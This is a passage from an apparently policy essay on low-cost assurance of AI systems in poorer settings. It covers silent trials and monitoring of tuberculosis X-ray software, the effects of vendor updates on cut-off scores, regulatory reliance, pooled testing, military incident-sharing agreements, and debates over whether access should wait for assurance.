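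| On the conditions the AI got wrong | Needed treatment withheld | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 31% | 40% |
| Clinician sees the wrong prediction | 41% | 55% |
| AI abstains and tells the clinician so | 42% | 41% |

Having the AI abstain prevented the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Some clinicians may have assumed that a patient didn't have a condition if the AI didn't mention it. Undertreatment rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 among the rest. That suggests training could help, but the experienced group also included more physicians.

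After launch, an operator that monitors results has to look deliberately for missed cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal. Watching for changes in the incoming images is cheaper because it needs no expert readings. However, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that detecting them depends heavily on sample size, so a small clinic would probably notice such changes late.

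There is little evidence on monitoring in practice. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 18 suitable studies of medical AI after development, and the few that followed systems in live use came mostly from rich countries. Even in the United States, many hospitals don't monitor their AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58 per cent of a national sample of American hospitals monitored theirs in 2024.

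### A low-budget sequence for a district hospital

Suppose a district hospital X-rays 16 adults with a cough each working day, or about 4,000 a year, and one in ten has tuberculosis. The hospital can run enough laboratory tests for all of them, but at $10 per test it can normally afford to test only 30 per cent, so clinicians use the X-rays to choose whom to test. The hospital wants software to choose instead. All these figures are invented.

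| Stage | What the hospital does | Extra cost of tests | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old X-rays, one week | Scores 300 stored X-rays and sets the cut-off so that 30 per cent of patients would get a test | None | Most patients with known tuberculosis score above the cut-off |
| Silent trial, 13 weeks | Scores 1,000 new patients, hides the scores from clinicians, and tests everyone | 700 tests, $7,000 | The software finds more cases than the clinicians do with the same number of tests |
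| Limited use | Lets the software choose who gets a test, but clinicians can always add a patient | 100 checks a month, $1,000 | Fewer than four of the 100 checks find tuberculosis |

Testing everyone in the silent trial ensures that no patient loses out because a warning stayed hidden. It also reveals the cases that both the software and the clinicians missed. Suppose the trial finds 100 cases, of which the clinicians would have caught 75 and the software 93. Only the software caught 24 of the cases, and only the clinicians caught six. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one trial in 700, so the hospital can be confident that the software is better than its present practice. By the formula above, the estimate that the software catches 93 per cent of cases has a margin of error of about 5 points. This matches the precision the Ghanaian study aimed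 for, with far fewer cases, because a high sensitivity is easier to measure precisely than a moderate one.

The software cleared 700 patients in the trial, and seven of them, or 1 per cent, had tuberculosis. During limited use, the hospital tests 100 randomly chosen cleared patients each month. If four or more have the disease, the hospital switches the software off, and clinicians go back to choosing patients until someone finds the cause. If the true rate is still 1 per cent, there is about a 2 per cent chance each month of four or more positive tests, so the hospital would stop needlessly in about one year in five. If the rate rises to 5 per cent, which means the software misses about 35 cases in 100, the hospital has a 74 per cent chance of switching it off in the first month and a 93 per cent chance of doing so within two.

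The rule detects smaller declines slowly. If the software starts missing 14 cases in 100 instead of seven, the hospital would take about seven months on average to stop using it. A larger monthly sample would catch this sooner, but the checks already cost $12,000 a year. In 2021 the Stop TB Partnership catalogue listed licences for two such products at $4,782 and $15,500, so a year of monitoring can cost more than the licence.

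The hospital should return the software to a silent trial after events such as a software update or a change of X-ray machine, without waiting for the monthly count. It also has to name someone who can switch the software off without asking permission.

A real hospital would have more trouble than this. *Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB* describes a programme in Nigeria that sent an average of 96 people a day for testing during its calibration phase, although its machines could handle only 32 tests. More than 35 per cent of the samples went to other laboratories or waited over 48 hours, and power cuts forced staff to repeat some tests. Tuberculosis is also an easy case, because a laboratory can usually confirm it within days, whereas the outcomes of emergency calls are much harder to trace.

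### Testing done for others

A small health ministry can save money by buying only products that WHO has evaluated, such as the six tuberculosis software products it approved in 2025. This rules out products that are generally bad at reading X-rays. But even a good product can fail with the wrong settings, and WHO advises health programmes to calibrate the cut-off score locally and keep monitoring. In Manila, using the manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340 cases that Carnimeo and colleagues found among people scoring 28 or more. A better central evaluation of the software's reading ability would not have prevented those misses, because they resulted from the cut-off.

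Regulators can also rely on one another's reviews. A country with three reviewers might accept an American or European decision and spend its own time on local questions, while remaining responsible for the product. This costs little, but the foreign decision may rest on less evidence than the regulator accepting it assumes. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found no published evidence for seven of 36 products for reading eye images. These products may work well, but their approval doesn't mean that anyone has shown they help patients.

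External auditors could check how the operator uses the product. An auditor visiting the district hospital could find out whether it tests its random sample each month and follows its stopping rule, without evaluating the model. The main obstacle is that a visit costs about as much at a small hospital as at a large one, though a group of hospitals could share an auditor. Audited airlines have fewer accidents, but the audits may not be the reason, and there is no comparable record for AI.

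AI safety institutes can help most by publishing their testing methods. A country without an institute could translate a published test of whether a model invents drug doses and run it, paying only for computing and a pharmacist's time. Sharing test results also helps with general faults, but few results will cover the X-ray software a clinic uses.

Operators could also pool their test cases, though this would not catch every local problem. Suppose 200 hospitals each contribute 15 cases, and the system fails on 20 per cent of patients at one hospital but never fails elsewhere. The average failure rate across all 3,000 cases would be only 0.1 per cent, which would make the system look excellent. But the 15 cases from the bad site have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one failure, so the network can find the problem if that hospital contributes cases and its results are examined separately.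 A failure rate of 2 per cent at one site would probably go undetected, because 15 cases have only a 26 per cent chance of revealing it.

### What developers and exporters can do

Developers could save operators a lot of work by documenting which version of a system they tested, in which countries and languages, on which machines and age groups, and with how many cases of each. This is free for the operator, and the developer should already have the information. If the list doesn't include children or portable X-ray machines, a hospital that treats children or uses those machines knows where to test first. But the documentation won't cover conditions that the developer never thought to record, such as the file format of a scan.

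Notice of software changes is just as important. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran three successive versions of the program used in Manila on X-rays of the same 9,912 people in rural South Africa. With the cut-off at 40, the versions missed 20, 11 and 33 per cent of confirmed tuberculosis cases. The newest version was about as good as the others at separating sick people from healthy ones, but it gave lower scores. A programme that upgraded from the second version to the newest without changing the cut-off would have tripled its missed cases. The developers didn't disclose what they had changed because they considered it proprietary, and Fehr and colleagues want regulators to require developers to explain their updates.

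*Beyond overall accuracy* reports that an update to another product had the opposite effect, raising scores. Keeping the old cut-off therefore reduced specificity from 46 to 23 per cent and would have overwhelmed laboratories with samples from healthy people. The paper recommends that programmes lock the version they use, run any new version alongside it without acting on its results, recalibrate, and keep the ability to revert.

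The district hospital could do most of this cheaply if it kept the 1,000 X-rays and laboratory results from its silent trial. When an update arrives, the hospital could rescore the X-rays with the new version in an afternoon and find the cut-off that still catches 93 of the 100 cases. Fehr and colleagues used stored X-rays in a similar way, but they caution that it isn't yet clear whether rescoring can replace a new pilot. Stored X-rays also become less useful as the hospital's patients or equipment change.

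Sellers and exporting governments can support local tests by lending staff or paying for laboratory work, or they can make access depend on the results. For example, a seller could deliver the software locked in silent mode and unlock it once the hospital had completed its trial. If the seller also paid for the 700 extra tests, the hospital would have both the means and a strong reason to do them. But a seller wants the sale, so someone else should judge the results. Staged access also isn't possible with downloaded weights.

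### Agreements between armed forces

Armed forces have more reason than hospitals to hide their failures, which an enemy could exploit. Confidence-building measures are meant to reduce the risk of accidental war despite this. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the American think tank CNAS, describes them as steps that build trust between states, such as notification, monitoring and greater openness. It gives the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as an example.

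An incident-sharing agreement for military AI could require each side to report when an autonomous system fires without authorisation or crosses a border by mistake. The other side would then be less likely to treat an accident as an attack. Reporting requires little of a small state, and it might have helped after India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022. Sharing the technical cause would do more to prevent the next accident, but it would also reveal a weakness, so allies are more likely than rivals to agree to it. CNAS warns that earlier attempts at restraint often collapsed once a war began.

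The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, goes further on testing. States that endorse it agree to test military AI for its intended uses throughout its working life, train the people who use it, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration isn't legally binding and has no inspectors. Endorsement is free, but it doesn't give a small army a test range, data or evaluators. The declaration's main use may be that a cautious officer can cite it when a commander wants to skip a test.

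Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the leader in a dangerous technology race shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. They compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power.

The leader shares knowledge because paying the laggard to stop racing doesn't work. If the leader promised yearly payments, it would eventually get too far ahead for the laggard to threaten to catch up, and would then stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise. In the model, this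 can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

But when the rewards of winning are high, the leader and a rival can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The leader has little reason to offer anything to a state too far behind to threaten to win, and a state that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up. Most resource-constrained states are far behind, so this bargain is more likely to restrain the second-strongest power than to help them. The model also leaves out spending on safety. A state that receives technology the leader has already tested may avoid some of the leader's mistakes, but it still has to find out whether the technology works in its own conditions.

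### Should access wait for assurance?

Some argue that developers and exporting states should withhold dangerous capabilities until operators can test and control them. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, and a poor state can't train a team of evaluators in the few months before an open-weight model matches the leading models. Others reply that limits make poorer countries more dependent on a few foreign companies and governments, and deny benefits to the people with the worst alternatives. The American order that suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 supports the point about dependence, since even a careful operator could have lost access.

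The case against limits is much stronger for uses like the district hospital's. Its software found 18 more cases per 1,000 patients than its clinicians did, so a year's delay would leave about 72 more people with undiagnosed tuberculosis. The software's mistakes affect one patient at a time, a laboratory test catches the false alarms, and the hospital can return to its old practice the same day. Making these patients wait for a national testing institute would be hard to justify.

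The case for limits is stronger when one mistake can harm many people who had no say in the decision, and when the existing way of doing the job works reasonably well. An AI agent that controls a power grid, a drone that chooses its own targets and a system that warns of nuclear attack all fit this description. Human engineers and officers already do these jobs, so waiting does less harm, and a silent trial would provide no examples of the rare events that matter most. An army under attack may disagree because delay can also cause deaths, but its neighbours would still bear part of the risk.

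The ambulance service falls between these cases. If its model only flags calls for a second look, there is little reason to deny the service access. If the model ranks every call on its own, a wrong ranking can kill a patient before anyone notices, so the service should have to show that it can find and correct such errors before it gets access.

Limits also don't create assurance capacity by themselves. A ministry that waits five years without collecting data or hiring evaluators will be no better prepared afterward. A limit is therefore easier to defend if it comes with conditions that a poor operator can realistically meet, and with help in meeting them. Such limits are harder to apply to general-purpose models, because people can use the same model to read a clinic's notes or to attack a power company's computers. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can allow the first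 use and block the second, but one that releases the weights has to decide about both at once.
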